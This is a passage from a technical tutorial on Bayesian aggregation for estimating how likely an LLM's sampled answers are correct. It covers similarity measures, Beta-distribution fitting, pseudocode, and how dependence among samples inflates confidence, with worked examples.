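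The prior p0 then has to be the share of correct answers among those 15, since the share among all 30 would be too low. Bayesian aggregation also gives a match the same weight whether the other answer was sampled at temperature 0.25 or 1.5, although agreement with an answer sampled at a higher temperature is usually stronger evidence.

Ye and colleagues use a simpler design. They judge only the answer the model gives at temperature 0, and use 10 answers drawn at temperature 1 to measure how widely the model's answers spread. Fadeeva and colleagues also score only the temperature-0 answer, but they compare it directly with each sample. In one of their examples, a small model asked which currency Cyprus uses answers "Cyprus pound" at temperature 0, while all ten samples correctly say "Euro", "euro" or "euros". The scored answer's average similarity to the samples is only 0.02. Scoring only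 the temperature-0 answer suits a user who will see one answer per question, but it yields only one labelled answer per question for fitting.

### Duplicates in short answers

Randomly sampled short answers often repeat each other. Fadeeva and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. When the answers were two to four tokens long, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one word for word, compared with about 17% at eight tokens or more. The researchers regard the repeats as wasted computation and object that the resulting confidence varies from run to run.

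Bayesian aggregation, though, uses repeated answers as its evidence. If ten samples give "Olympia" seven times and "Corinth" three times, deleting the duplicates leaves one of each and no basis for choosing between them. Repeats are wasteful only if the user has another way to learn how probable each answer is.

Fadeeva and colleagues use token probabilities to weight the similarities. They replace random draws with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. This produces a list of distinct answers with known probabilities. They weight each answer by its probability divided by the total for the list, then use the weighted average of the similarities instead of the plain average.

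In one example, the ten candidates include "sixth" (with weight 0.314), "6" (0.169) and "6th" (0.104), and all ten weights add up to 0.776. If these three candidates count as the same answer and the other seven as different, the weighted similarity for "sixth" is 0.587/0.776, or 0.76. Without weights it would be 3/10. Only four of ten random samples for the same question were "sixth" or "6".

The weighted estimate has an error of its own, because it ignores every answer outside the list. Let m be the total probability of the M candidates, d the difference between the average dissimilarity inside and outside the list, and σ the standard deviation of dissimilarity over all possible answers. The squared error of the beam estimate is (1 − m)²d², while the expected squared error of M random samples is σ²/M. Beam search therefore has the lower error when

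(1 − m)|d| < σ/√M

Fadeeva and colleagues also give a simpler condition, m > 1 − 1/(2√M), which they say is sufficient whatever the distribution. For ten candidates the threshold is 0.842, and 22.7% of the trivia questions passed it. But this condition does not follow from the first, because it uses the largest possible value of σ, 1/2, and a guarantee needs the smallest. Suppose ten candidates have a total probability of 0.85 and all agree with the scored answer, while every other answer disagrees completely. Then d is 1 and σ² is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Random sampling has an error of 0.013 and beam search has an error of 0.023, even though m is above the threshold. Since σ² is always at least m(1 − m)d², a safe threshold is M/(M + 1), or 0.909 for ten candidates.

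The experiments do not depend on this threshold. Fadeeva and colleagues measured how much the remaining answers improve as the least certain ones are discarded, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six sets of questions, beam search improved the dissimilarity score for all six models tested, but only by 0.001 to 0.046, and the margins of error were often as large as the gain. For Gemma 3 4B, the average AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.848. The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more.

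Beam search cannot help with a misconception either. In another of their examples, the model names Canberra as the capital of the state of Victoria in all five samples. Beam search lowers the confidence only from 1 to 0.9, and the correct answer, Melbourne, gets a probability of 0.07.

### Distinct candidates in a Bayesian update

The likelihood ratio t/((1 − t)C) assumes that the second answer is a random draw. Beam search breaks this assumption because its candidates differ from one another by design. The method in *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also breaks it, because it deliberately replaces words in a first answer to change its meaning. However, that method needs fewer samples and no search for a good temperature.

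Suppose that, for random draws, a match triples the odds that an answer is correct, a mismatch halves them, and the prior is 0.5. Among the ten beam candidates above, "sixth" has two matches and seven mismatches, which gives odds of 3² × 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.07. The model gives this answer more than half the time, but the confidence falls to about 0.07 because the update counts each distinct spelling once instead of counting random draws.

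Weights do not fully fix this. Treating the weighted similarity of 0.76 as the share of matches in n random draws requires a value for n, which beam search does not supply. The confidence is 0.66 with n = 1 and 0.999 with n = 10. It is safer to treat the weighted average as a single piece of evidence and use labelled questions to estimate its distributions for correct and for wrong answers.

### Five measures of similarity

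The following measures all suit Bayesian aggregation in principle, because each gives a score from 0 to 1 or can easily be adjusted to do so.

- **Jaccard**, as before, is the share of all the distinct words in two texts that appear in both.
- **Rouge-1** is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of the two texts, with repeated words counted.
- **Rouge-L** works like Rouge-1 but counts only the words in the longest shared sequence.
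- **Embedding cosine** uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. It can be negative, in which case the user has to rescale it or replace it with 0.
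- **Mutual entailment** uses a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "A city in Greece" follows from "Olympia", but "Olympia" does not follow from "a city in Greece", so the user has to check both directions.

Lin and colleagues score the similarity of two answers by averaging the probability of entailment in the two directions. They count the answers as a match only if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions.

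The table applies the three word-based measures to answers in English and to queries in SQL, the usual language for database requests. It splits the texts at spaces and ignores commas.

| First text | Second text | Same meaning? | Jaccard | Rouge-1 | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece | Yes | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Zeus was the patron god of Olympia | Zeus was the patron god of Corinth | No | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
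| France beat Brazil | Brazil beat France | No | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE age > 30` | `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE age < 30` | No | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| `SELECT name FROM singer WHERE age > 30` | `SELECT T1.name FROM singer AS T1 WHERE T1.age > 30` | Yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In both the Zeus pairs and the SQL pairs, the texts that disagree score higher than the texts that agree. Adding "not" to the seven-word sentence about Olympia reverses its meaning, but the two versions still have a Jaccard score of 0.88. Some software also strips punctuation before comparing words, which makes the queries for singers over 30 and under 30 identical, so all three measures give 1.

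Asking for only the answer, rather than a full sentence, removes much of this problem. In their SQL prompt, Bhattacharjya and colleagues tell the model not to use an alias such as T1 when a query involves only one table, which rules out the second query in the last row. Converting everything to lower case makes "Euro" match "euro", though "euros" still scores 0.

Entailment handles the English examples better, at least in principle, and Lin and colleagues use the Olympia pair as an example of two answers with the same meaning. But entailment is a poor choice for code. Ye and colleagues got bad results from it on function calls, which are commands with a strict format. They did better by parsing each call into its parts and comparing those, which can ignore differences in spacing or argument order.

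If neither text repeats a word, Rouge-1 equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score. The two measures then contain the same information on different scales, so switching between them should make little difference once the model is refitted.

### What makes a measure good evidence

A similarity measure can misjudge individual pairs and still be useful, as long as its scores for correct answers are distributed differently from its scores for wrong ones. For example, if 60% of the comparisons for correct answers give a high score and 20% of those for wrong answers do, a high score has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, and a low score has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

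Xiao and colleagues plotted these distributions for Jaccard. For short factual answers, the scores of correct answers cluster near 1 and those of wrong answers near 0. The two groups overlap more for SQL and are hardest to separate for summaries.

A coarse measure produces too much overlap. Xiao and colleagues tested one that sorts SQL queries into three types (simple, join and nested) and scores a pair 1 if the types match and 0 otherwise. All the queries in the table above are simple, so every pair scores 1. On the Spider database requests, correct queries shared a type with other queries only about 10 percentage points more often than wrong queries did. On BIRD, a harder set, this measure was also the worst of six at separating correct queries from wrong ones.

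If the shares are 80% for correct queries and 70% for wrong ones, a match has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. But if all 30 queries have the same type, Bayesian aggregation multiplies 29 of these ratios together and gets 48. With a prior of 0.3, the confidence rises to 0.95 merely because every query was simple.

The difference between the two averages is not enough to judge a measure. On Spider, the difference was 0.08 for embedding cosine, smaller than for query type. Yet Xiao and colleagues could reliably confirm it with groups of three or four questions for embedding cosine, but needed about eight for query type. A small difference is informative if the scores vary little around their averages, and scores that can only be 0 or 1, like those for query type, vary a great deal.

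The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the sampling method. When Fadeeva and colleagues replaced entailment with a model trained to rate sentence similarity, the score for Gemma 3 4B with random samples fell from 0.630 to 0.567, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Switching to beam search had raised it by only 0.020.

### Keeping the procedure the same

Bhattacharjya and colleagues note that their trained methods are more likely to work when the user samples answers the same way in fitting the methods as in applying them. Keeping the same similarity measure also makes them more likely to work, because the likelihood ratios are fitted to one measure's scores on answers sampled in one way.

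Suppose a user fits the model at temperature 1, where correct answers match 60% of other answers and wrong ones match 20%. The user then lowers the temperature, and the shares rise to 90% and 60%. One answer has five matches, four mismatches and a prior of 0.5. With the old shares, each match multiplies the odds by 3 and each mismatch by 0.5, which gives odds of 3⁵ × 0.5⁴ = 15.2, or a confidence of 0.94. With the new shares, the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.25, so the odds should be 1.5⁵ × 0.25⁴ = 0.03. The answer is almost certainly wrong, because a correct one would rarely have so many mismatches at the new temperature.

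Such a change can happen without any action by the user, for example when a provider updates a model or changes its default settings. It often shows in the similarity scores before anyone labels an answer. In this example, if half the answers are correct, the average share of matches rises from 40% to 75%. Easier questions could also cause a rise, so the user has to label a new batch of answers to find the cause. If confidence is now well above accuracy, the user needs to refit the confidence model. To make the comparison possible, the user should record the model version, prompt, temperatures, top-k and top-p settings, text cleaning and similarity measure at the time of fitting.

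## Fitting the model and computing the posterior

Once the user has chosen the sampling settings and the similarity measure, each answer has a list of similarity scores. Bayesian aggregation uses a single formula to convert that list into a probability. The user estimates the formula's parameters from labelled questions.

### The formula and its derivation

Suppose a user has compared an answer with n others and obtained the similarity scores s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Let f₁(s) be the probability of a score s if the scored answer is correct, and f₀(s) the probability of the same score if it is wrong. In this notation, the formula that Bhattacharjya and colleagues give is

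confidence = p0 · f₁(s₁) ⋯ f₁(sₙ) / [p0 · f₁(s₁) ⋯ f₁(sₙ) + (1 − p0) · f₀(s₁) ⋯ f₀(sₙ)]

The numerator is the probability that the answer is correct and has these scores. The denominator adds the probability that the answer is wrong and has these scores.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which on its own gives

confidence = p0 · P(s₁, …, sₙ | correct) / [p0 · P(s₁, …, sₙ | correct) + (1 − p0) · P(s₁, …, sₙ | wrong)]

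This is exact, but it requires the probability of every possible combination of scores. Mitchell (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, calculates that n yes-or-no pieces of evidence have 2ⁿ possible combinations, so the user would have to estimate 2(2ⁿ − 1) separate probabilities. With 29 comparisons, that is about 1.07 billion.

Conditional independence removes most of these probabilities. For a correct answer, the probability of two scores is P(s₁ | correct) × P(s₂ | s₁, correct). If the first score doesn't help predict the second once we know that the answer is correct, the last factor is P(s₂ | correct). Repeating this step for all the scores turns the joint probability into a product with one factor per comparison. With 29 yes-or-no comparisons, we have to estimate 58 probabilities, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers in each comparison.

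The formula also assumes that similarity scores depend only on whether the scored answer is correct. Every factor can therefore use the same f₁ and f₀, regardless of the question's difficulty, the other answer's temperature, or whether the other answer is correct. This reduces the 58 probabilities to two, the chance of a match for a correct answer and for a wrong one.

Bayesian aggregation is a naive Bayes classifier, which means it assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. It also assumes that the same pair of distributions applies to every piece of evidence. Neither assumption is exactly true of sampled answers, but the user could not fit the model without them.

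Dividing the probability that the answer is correct by the probability that it is wrong gives the odds form of the rule, and taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(p0 / (1 − p0)) + ln(f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)) + ⋯ + ln(f₁(sₙ)/f₀(sₙ))

Each score adds an amount to the total, L. The amount is positive if the score is more probable for a correct answer than for a wrong one, and negative if it is less probable. It does not depend on the other scores or their order. The confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ).

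### Beta distributions for similarity scores

If every comparison is a match or a mismatch, f₁ and f₀ are just the shares of matches and mismatches among labelled answers. Jaccard and similar measures can take many values between 0 and 1, so the user needs a curve instead. Bhattacharjya and colleagues use a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b:

f(s) = sᵃ⁻¹ (1 − s)ᵇ⁻¹ / B(a, b)

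Here B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The height of the curve is a density, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. This is not a problem because the likelihood ratio divides one height by another at the same score.

A larger a moves the curve towards 1, and a larger b moves it towards 0. The curve has a single hump if both are above 1, is flat if both equal 1, and is U-shaped if both are below 1. The Jaccard scores of short answers are roughly U-shaped, since most of them are near 0 or 1. Beta(4,2) is 20s³(1 − s), which peaks at 0.75, and Beta(2,4) is its mirror image, 20s(1 − s)³, which peaks at 0.25.

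The model has five parameters: a₁ and b₁ for correct answers, a₀ and b₀ for wrong answers, and the prior p0.

To fit the two curves, the user collects the scores of correct answers in one list and those of wrong answers in another. The similarity between a correct answer and a wrong one goes into both lists, because it is evidence about each of them. The simplest way to fit a Beta distribution to a list is to match its mean m and variance v:

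a = m · (m(1 − m)/v − 1)

b = (1 − m) · (m(1 − m)/v − 1)

StatProofBook, an online collection of proofs in statistics, derives both formulas. Suppose the scores of correct answers have a mean of 0.667 and a variance of 0.0317. Then m(1 − m) is 0.222, dividing by v gives 7.01, and subtracting 1 gives 6.01. Multiplying by 0.667 gives a = 4.01 and multiplying by 0.333 gives b = 2.00, so the fitted curve is very nearly Beta(4,2). If the scores of wrong answers have a mean of 0.333 and the same variance, their curve is Beta(2,4). With the same mean, a larger variance makes both parameters smaller, so correct answers with a variance of 0.0556 would give Beta(2,1).

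The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which finds the a and b that make the observed scores most probable. Its equations use the averages of ln s and ln(1 − s) instead of the mean and variance, and they have to be solved numerically. The documentation for *ebeta*, a function in the R package EnvStats, gives these equations. Bhattacharjya and colleagues do not state which method they used.

Whichever method the user chooses, plotting the likelihood ratio from 0 to 1 is worthwhile because two curves that each look reasonable can have an unreasonable ratio. Suppose correct answers fit Beta(4,2), while the scores of wrong answers cluster near 0 and 1 and fit Beta(0.5,0.5). The ratio peaks at 2.96 at a similarity of 0.7 and falls to 0.06 at 0.99. A near-perfect match would then be treated as strong evidence that the answer is wrong. That could be a real effect of repeated errors, but it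 could also come from forcing a Beta curve onto scores it doesn't fit.

### Setting the prior and splitting the data

The prior is the share of correct answers among labelled answers of the kind the user will score. In a small training set, this share can be 0, for example if a model fails all 20 hard questions in the set. Every confidence would then be 0, however well the answers agreed. Mitchell describes a standard remedy called smoothing, which adds imaginary examples to each class. Adding one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer changes the estimate from 0/20 to 1/22, or about 0.045.

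Mitchell suggests that a hundred independent examples will usually put such an estimate within a few percentage points of the truth. If the true share is 0.4, the standard error with 100 examples is 0.049. But several answers to one question are not independent. If a model gives the same answer to a question in nearly every run, 15 answers contain little more information about the prior than one does. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of questions than to the number of answers. The same is true for the Beta parameters. Scoring 15 answers to each of 500 questions against 29 others each gives 217,500 scores, but these come from only 500 questions.

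A user who expects harder questions usually needs to refit the two curves along with the prior, p0. Lowering p0 alone is correct only if the curves stay the same. A correct answer matches another with probability t, so when accuracy falls, correct answers also match less often.

When the user sets labelled questions aside for testing, all the answers to a question have to go on the same side of the split. Suppose a user splits ten answers to one question into five for training and five for testing. Of the 45 pairs, 25 join a training answer to a test answer, so the same 25 scores would be used both to fit the model and to test it. Identical answers with identical labels would also appear on both sides. The test would then measure performance on new answers to questions the model was fitted on, but the user wants to know how it performs on new questions. A model with five parameters cannot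 memorise individual questions, so the harm may be small, but the overlap could considerably inflate the test results of a more flexible model.

Bhattacharjya and colleagues randomly split their data in half and repeat the experiment five times, but do not say whether they keep the answers to each question together. Some of their datasets also contain related questions. CoQA has series of connected questions about one passage, and Spider has many questions about the same database. If the user's future questions will be about new passages or databases, splitting by passage or database gives a more realistic test.

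### One answer worked in full

Take Beta(4,2) for correct answers and Beta(2,4) for wrong ones. The factor of 20 cancels, and the likelihood ratio of a score s is

s³(1 − s) / (s(1 − s)³) = (s / (1 − s))²

A score of 0.5 has a ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way. Suppose the prior is 0.4 (odds of 0.667) and the answer's similarities to five others are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.3. The last column of the table gives the confidence after each score.

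| Similarity | Density if correct | Density if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm of the ratio | Confidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.048 | 0.128 | 16 | 2.77 | 0.914 |
| 0.7 | 2.058 | 0.378 | 5.44 | 1.69 | 0.983 |
| 0.6 | 1.728 | 0.768 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 0.992 |
| 0.75 | 2.109 | 0.234 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.378 | 2.058 | 0.184 | −1.69 | 0.995 |

The product of the five ratios is 324. Multiplying by the prior odds gives posterior odds of 216, which is a confidence of 216/217, or about 0.995. The scores of 0.7 and 0.3 cancel, so the product comes entirely from the other three. The prior has little influence here, since halving it to 0.2 lowers the confidence only to 0.988.

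The mean similarity of 0.63 measures how alike the answers are, so it is on a different scale from the posterior probability. The model compares it with the training data, where correct answers averaged 0.667 and wrong ones 0.333. A mean of 0.63 is therefore much more typical of a correct answer.

### Whether five comparisons can justify 0.995

If the fitted curves and both assumptions were exactly right, only one in 217 answers with these odds would be wrong. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five numbers, one of which is evidence against the answer.

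Small errors in the curves can change the confidence substantially. If the true distribution for wrong answers is Beta(2,3), with a mean of 0.4 instead of 0.333, the product of the ratios falls from 324 to 17.5 and the confidence falls to 0.92. The chance that the answer is wrong is then about 8%, 17 times as high as before. An estimate of the mean from a modest training set could easily be off by this much.

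Overlap between the scores also affects the confidence. All five come from comparisons with the same answer, so if a wrong answer happens to share its phrasing with most of the samples, all five scores will be high together. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) work out an extreme case in *Beta calibration*, where a naive Bayes classifier receives several copies of one piece of evidence. If one copy justifies a probability of 0.7, starting from even odds, then five copies produce 0.986, although the last four add no information. In the worked example, if the five scores together provided only as much evidence as one typical score, the likelihood ratio would be the fifth root of 324, or 3.2, and the confidence would be 0.68.

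The problem grows with the number of samples. With these two curves, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio averages 1.67 for a correct answer, so a typical comparison multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 5.3. After 29 typical comparisons, the odds would be about 6 × 10²⁰ to 1. No set of labelled questions could confirm such odds, and mistakes in the reference answers alone are far more common than one in 6 × 10²⁰. The 0.995 is therefore a reason to rank this answer above one that gets 0.9, but a user would need to check it on labelled questions before treating it as an error rate of one in 217.

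### The link to logistic regression

Substituting the two Beta curves into the logarithmic form shows that the posterior depends on the scores only through two sums:

ln(posterior odds) = K + (a₁ − a₀) · (ln s₁ + ⋯ + ln sₙ) + (b₁ − b₀) · (ln(1 − s₁) + ⋯ + ln(1 − sₙ))

The constant K is ln(p0/(1 − p0)) + n · ln(B(a₀, b₀)/B(a₁, b₁)). In the worked example, the two values of B are equal, so K is ln(0.667), or −0.41. The coefficients are 2 and −2, and the sums are −2.58 and −5.47. The total is 5.38, or ln(216).

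This has the form of logistic regression, which computes the log odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of inputs. Kull and colleagues derive the equivalent result for correcting a single score s from an existing classifier, with ln s and −ln(1 − s) as the inputs. Bayesian aggregation uses the same algebra but adds up each input over all the comparisons.

Bayesian aggregation and logistic regression differ in how they set the weights. In Bayesian aggregation, the weights follow from two curves that the user fits separately, without checking how well the combination predicts correctness. Logistic regression uses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If all five scores were always copies of one another, Bayesian aggregation would still apply weights of 2 and −2 to each, while logistic regression could give weights a fifth as large. Mitchell notes more generally that logistic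 regression is not tied to conditional independence in the way that naive Bayes is.

Logistic regression also doesn't need the scores to follow Beta distributions. As Kull and colleagues note in *Beyond sigmoids* (2017), a longer version of their paper, only the ratio of the two densities has to have the same form as a ratio of Beta densities. Many pairs of densities share the same ratio; Beta(5,3) and Beta(3,5), for example, also give (s/(1 − s))².

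One argument for the Bayesian version is that it may need less training data. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan proved that logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes when training data are plentiful, but found that naive Bayes can approach its own limiting error rate with fewer examples, sometimes a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. This is weak support for Bayesian aggregation, because the Beta version has only two inputs, the two sums, and logistic regression on them has only three numbers to estimate. Ng and Jordan also measured how often the classifiers chose the wrong class, not whether their probabilities were calibrated.

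The Bayesian version has a more practical advantage when the number of samples varies. The formula for K contains n, so the same five parameters give a posterior for 9 comparisons or for 29. A logistic regression fitted to sums over 29 comparisons has a constant and weights suited to 29, so the user would have to refit it for 9.

### The geometric mean

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and its logarithm is the average of their logarithms. The first sum in the formula is therefore n times the logarithm of the geometric mean of the similarities, G. The second is n times the logarithm of the geometric mean of the dissimilarities, 1 − s, which we can call H. With Beta(4,2) and Beta(2,4), the posterior odds are

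prior odds × (G/H)²ⁿ

In the worked example, G is 0.597 and H is 0.335. Their ratio is 1.78, which raised to the tenth power is 324. The calculation does not use the ordinary mean, 0.63.

If the two curves have the same b, the second sum drops out and only G matters. With Beta(2,1) for correct answers and the flat Beta(1,1) for wrong ones, each likelihood ratio is 2s. The product of the ratios for the five scores is then 2.42, which gives a confidence of 0.62. The curve for correct answers has the same mean as before, 0.667, but both curves are so spread out that the scores are much weaker evidence.

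Geometric means are more sensitive than ordinary ones to values near 0. Suppose the answer has a sixth similarity of 0.01, perhaps because one sample broke off early or was in the wrong format. The ordinary mean falls only from 0.63 to 0.53, but the likelihood ratio of the new score is (0.01/0.99)², or 1/9,801, so the confidence falls from 0.995 to 0.02. A single faulty sample can outweigh five good ones. The user should look for such samples before fitting and treat them the same way when scoring new questions.

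### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

The formula fails when a score is exactly 0 or 1, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Beta(4,2) and Beta(2,4) both have a density of 0 at 0 and 1, so the likelihood ratio is 0/0. If a parameter is below 1, the density is infinite at one end. Maximum likelihood fitting also fails, because a single score of 0 makes the average of ln s infinite. Fitting by matching the mean and variance still works, but the formula still fails when the user scores an answer with a similarity of 0 or 1.

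Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are common because most pairs of short answers are either identical or share no words. *Ordered beta regression* describes two general remedies, moving these values inwards or modelling them separately. Bhattacharjya and colleagues do not state which remedy they used, if any, so another researcher could follow their description and get different confidences.

The simplest way to move the values inwards is clipping, which replaces 0 with a small number such as 0.01, and 1 with 0.99. *Beta Regression in R* gives a smoother version, which it credits to Smithson and Verkuilen's *A better lemon squeezer?* (2006). This version replaces each score s with (s(N − 1) + 0.5)/N, where N is the number of data points. For N = 100, a score of 1 becomes 0.995.

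With fixed curves, the clipping limit largely determines how much an exact match counts. For Beta(4,2) and Beta(2,4), a match clipped to 0.99 has a likelihood ratio of 9,801, and one clipped to 0.999 has a ratio of about a million. Under Smithson and Verkuilen's formula, the ratio is about 40,000 for N = 100 and 4 million for N = 1,000, so collecting more data would make the same match a hundred times stronger as evidence.

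Refitting the curves to the clipped scores does not solve the problem. Suppose every score is 0 or 1, and that correct answers match 60% of other answers and wrong ones match 20%. The ratios are then the same as before, 3 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch. If the user clips the scores to 0.01 and 0.99 and fits the two Beta curves by mean and variance, the ratios become 1.14 and 0.93, and nearly all the evidence is lost. This happens because the fitted curves put most of their area even closer to 0 and 1 than the clipped scores, so their heights at 0.01 and 0.99 poorly reflect how often those scores occur.

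Giving scores of exactly 0 and exactly 1 their own probabilities is therefore safer. The user counts how often correct answers score 0, 1 and something in between, does the same for wrong answers, and fits the Beta curves only to the scores in between. The likelihood ratio for a score of 1 is then the share of correct answers that score 1 divided by the share of wrong answers that do. For a score in between, the user multiplies the ratio of the two Beta densities by the ratio of the shares of correct and wrong answers that score in between.

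For example, suppose that 30% of the scores of correct answers are 1 and 10% are 0, and that these shares are reversed for wrong answers. A score of 1 then has a ratio of 3, and a score of 0 has a ratio of 1/3. Scores in between make up 60% of both groups, so that share has no effect. If the score of 0.8 in the worked example were 1, its ratio would be 3 instead of 16, and the confidence would be 0.976. An exact match would then count for less than a similarity of 0.8. This is possible, since wrong answers can repeat each other word for word, but it is also a reason to check how well the curves fit near the top.

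The separate probabilities add four parameters, for a total of nine, and they need smoothing too. If none of 200 scores of wrong answers is exactly 1, the estimated share is 0, and any exact match would raise the posterior probability of a correct answer to 1. Adding one imaginary score to each of the three categories makes the share 1/203. Clipping is probably adequate for long summaries, which are rarely identical. For short answers, most of the evidence comes from the separate probabilities, and the user can drop the Beta curves if almost no scores fall between 0 and 1.

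### The procedure in pseudocode

The version below uses smoothing, assigns separate probabilities to 0 and 1, and is fitted using the mean and variance. In the arrays, index 1 stands for correct answers and index 0 for wrong ones.

```
FIT (training questions, with all answers to a question kept together)
    for each question:
        draw the answers and label each one 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong)
        for each answer i that the user would score:
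            for every other answer k to the same question:
                add similarity(i, k) to scores[label of i]

    p0 = (correct answers scored + 1) / (all answers scored + 2)

    for r in 0, 1:
        N       = number of values in scores[r]
        zero[r] = (number equal to 0 + 1) / (N + 3)
        one[r]  = (number equal to 1 + 1) / (N + 3)
        mid[r]  = 1 - zero[r] - one[r]
        m, v    = mean and variance of the values between 0 and 1
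        q       = m * (1 - m) / v - 1
        a[r], b[r] = m * q, (1 - m) * q

CONFIDENCE (answer i to a new question)
    L = ln(p0 / (1 - p0))
    for every other answer k to the same question:
        s = similarity(i, k)
        if s = 0:       L = L + ln(zero[1] / zero[0])
        else if s = 1:  L = L + ln(one[1] / one[0])
        else:           L = L + ln(mid[1] / mid[0])
                              + ln(Beta(s; a[1], b[1]) / Beta(s; a[0], b[0]))
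    return 1 / (1 + exp(-L))
```

The five-score example is a good test of the code. The second function should return 216/217 when p0 = 0.4, the values of mid are equal, and the parameters are those of Beta(4,2) and Beta(2,4). Reordering the scores should not change the result.

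## Where the independence assumptions fail and how to correct the result

Bayesian aggregation treats every similarity score as independent evidence, but one score helps to predict the next, even when we know whether the scored answer is correct. Although the software draws each sampled answer separately, the draws are independent only for someone who already knows how likely the model is to give each answer to the question. The user doesn't know this, and every score provides some information about it.

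### Three sources of dependence

Every score compares the answer being scored with another sample, so anything unusual about that answer affects all the scores. For example, if nine samples are "Olympia" and a tenth is a correct eight-word sentence that names Olympia, the sentence's Jaccard similarity to each of the others is only 0.125. With Beta(4,2) for correct answers and Beta(2,4) for wrong ones, each score has a likelihood ratio of (0.125/0.875)², or 1/49. Multiplying the nine ratios gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which counts the answer's only unusual feature, its length, nine times.

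Matching answers by meaning removes this problem but leaves a smaller one, because one match between wrong answers makes another more likely. Suppose again that 50% of the wrong answers to a question are "12", 30% are "15" and 20% are "20". Two wrong answers match 38% of the time. After one match, the scored answer is more likely to be the common "12", so the chance that it matches another wrong answer rises to (0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³)/0.38, or 42%.

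The question's difficulty also affects all the samples. A correct answer matches nearly every other sample when the question is easy but may match almost none when it is hard. A few matches suggest that the question is easy, which makes further matches more likely.

Finally, near-duplicate samples repeat one piece of evidence, because two nearly identical texts have nearly the same similarity to a third. At the extreme, a low temperature and a tight top-p limit leave only one token to choose from at every step, so five samples are copies of one text. If a match triples the odds, treating the five copies as independent multiplies the odds by 243, although only the first copy is evidence.

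Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly repeated outputs depend on each other. They had seven open models judge whether a response agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. Statisticians convert such a correlation r into an effective number of independent observations:

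effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

By this formula, the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to whether sampled answers are correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 32 samples reached 96–98% of the ceiling for three model families. That implies a correlation of very roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and a ceiling of about two independent samples. Neither study measured similarity scores, so their figures are only a guide to how large the problem may be.

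### A mixture of easy and hard questions

Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. On every question, the wrong answers split evenly between two values, so C is 0.5. An answer then belongs to one of four groups.

| Question | Scored answer | Share of all answers | Chance that another sample matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.9 |
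| Easy | Wrong | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Hard | Correct | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Hard | Wrong | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

An answer matches six of nine others. The independent model ignores difficulty, so it uses one average match probability for correct answers and one for wrong answers:

- The prior is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, which gives odds of 0.55/0.45 = 1.22.
- A correct answer matches with probability (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.2)/0.55 = 0.773.
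- A wrong answer matches with probability (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.4)/0.45 = 0.361.
- A match has a likelihood ratio of 0.773/0.361 = 2.14, and a mismatch has a ratio of 0.227/0.639 = 0.356.
- Six matches and three mismatches give 2.14⁶ × 0.356³ = 4.32.
- The posterior odds are 1.22 × 4.32 = 5.28, so the confidence is 5.28/6.28 = 0.84.

The exact calculation multiplies the match probabilities within each group and only then adds the groups together:

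- Easy and correct: 0.45 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1³ = 0.000239
- Hard and correct: 0.10 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³ = 0.000003
- Easy and wrong: 0.05 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³, which is below 0.000000001
- Hard and wrong: 0.40 × 0.4⁶ × 0.6³ = 0.000354

The two correct groups add up to 0.000242 and the two wrong groups to 0.000354. The probability that the answer is correct is 0.000242/0.000596, or 0.41.

The independent model goes wrong because it predicts that correct answers will have about seven matches out of nine. Correct answers actually average 8.1 matches on easy questions and 1.8 on hard ones, and few fall in between. The independent model predicts that 21% of correct answers will have exactly six matches, but only 3.7% do.

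| Matches out of nine | Confidence, independent model | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
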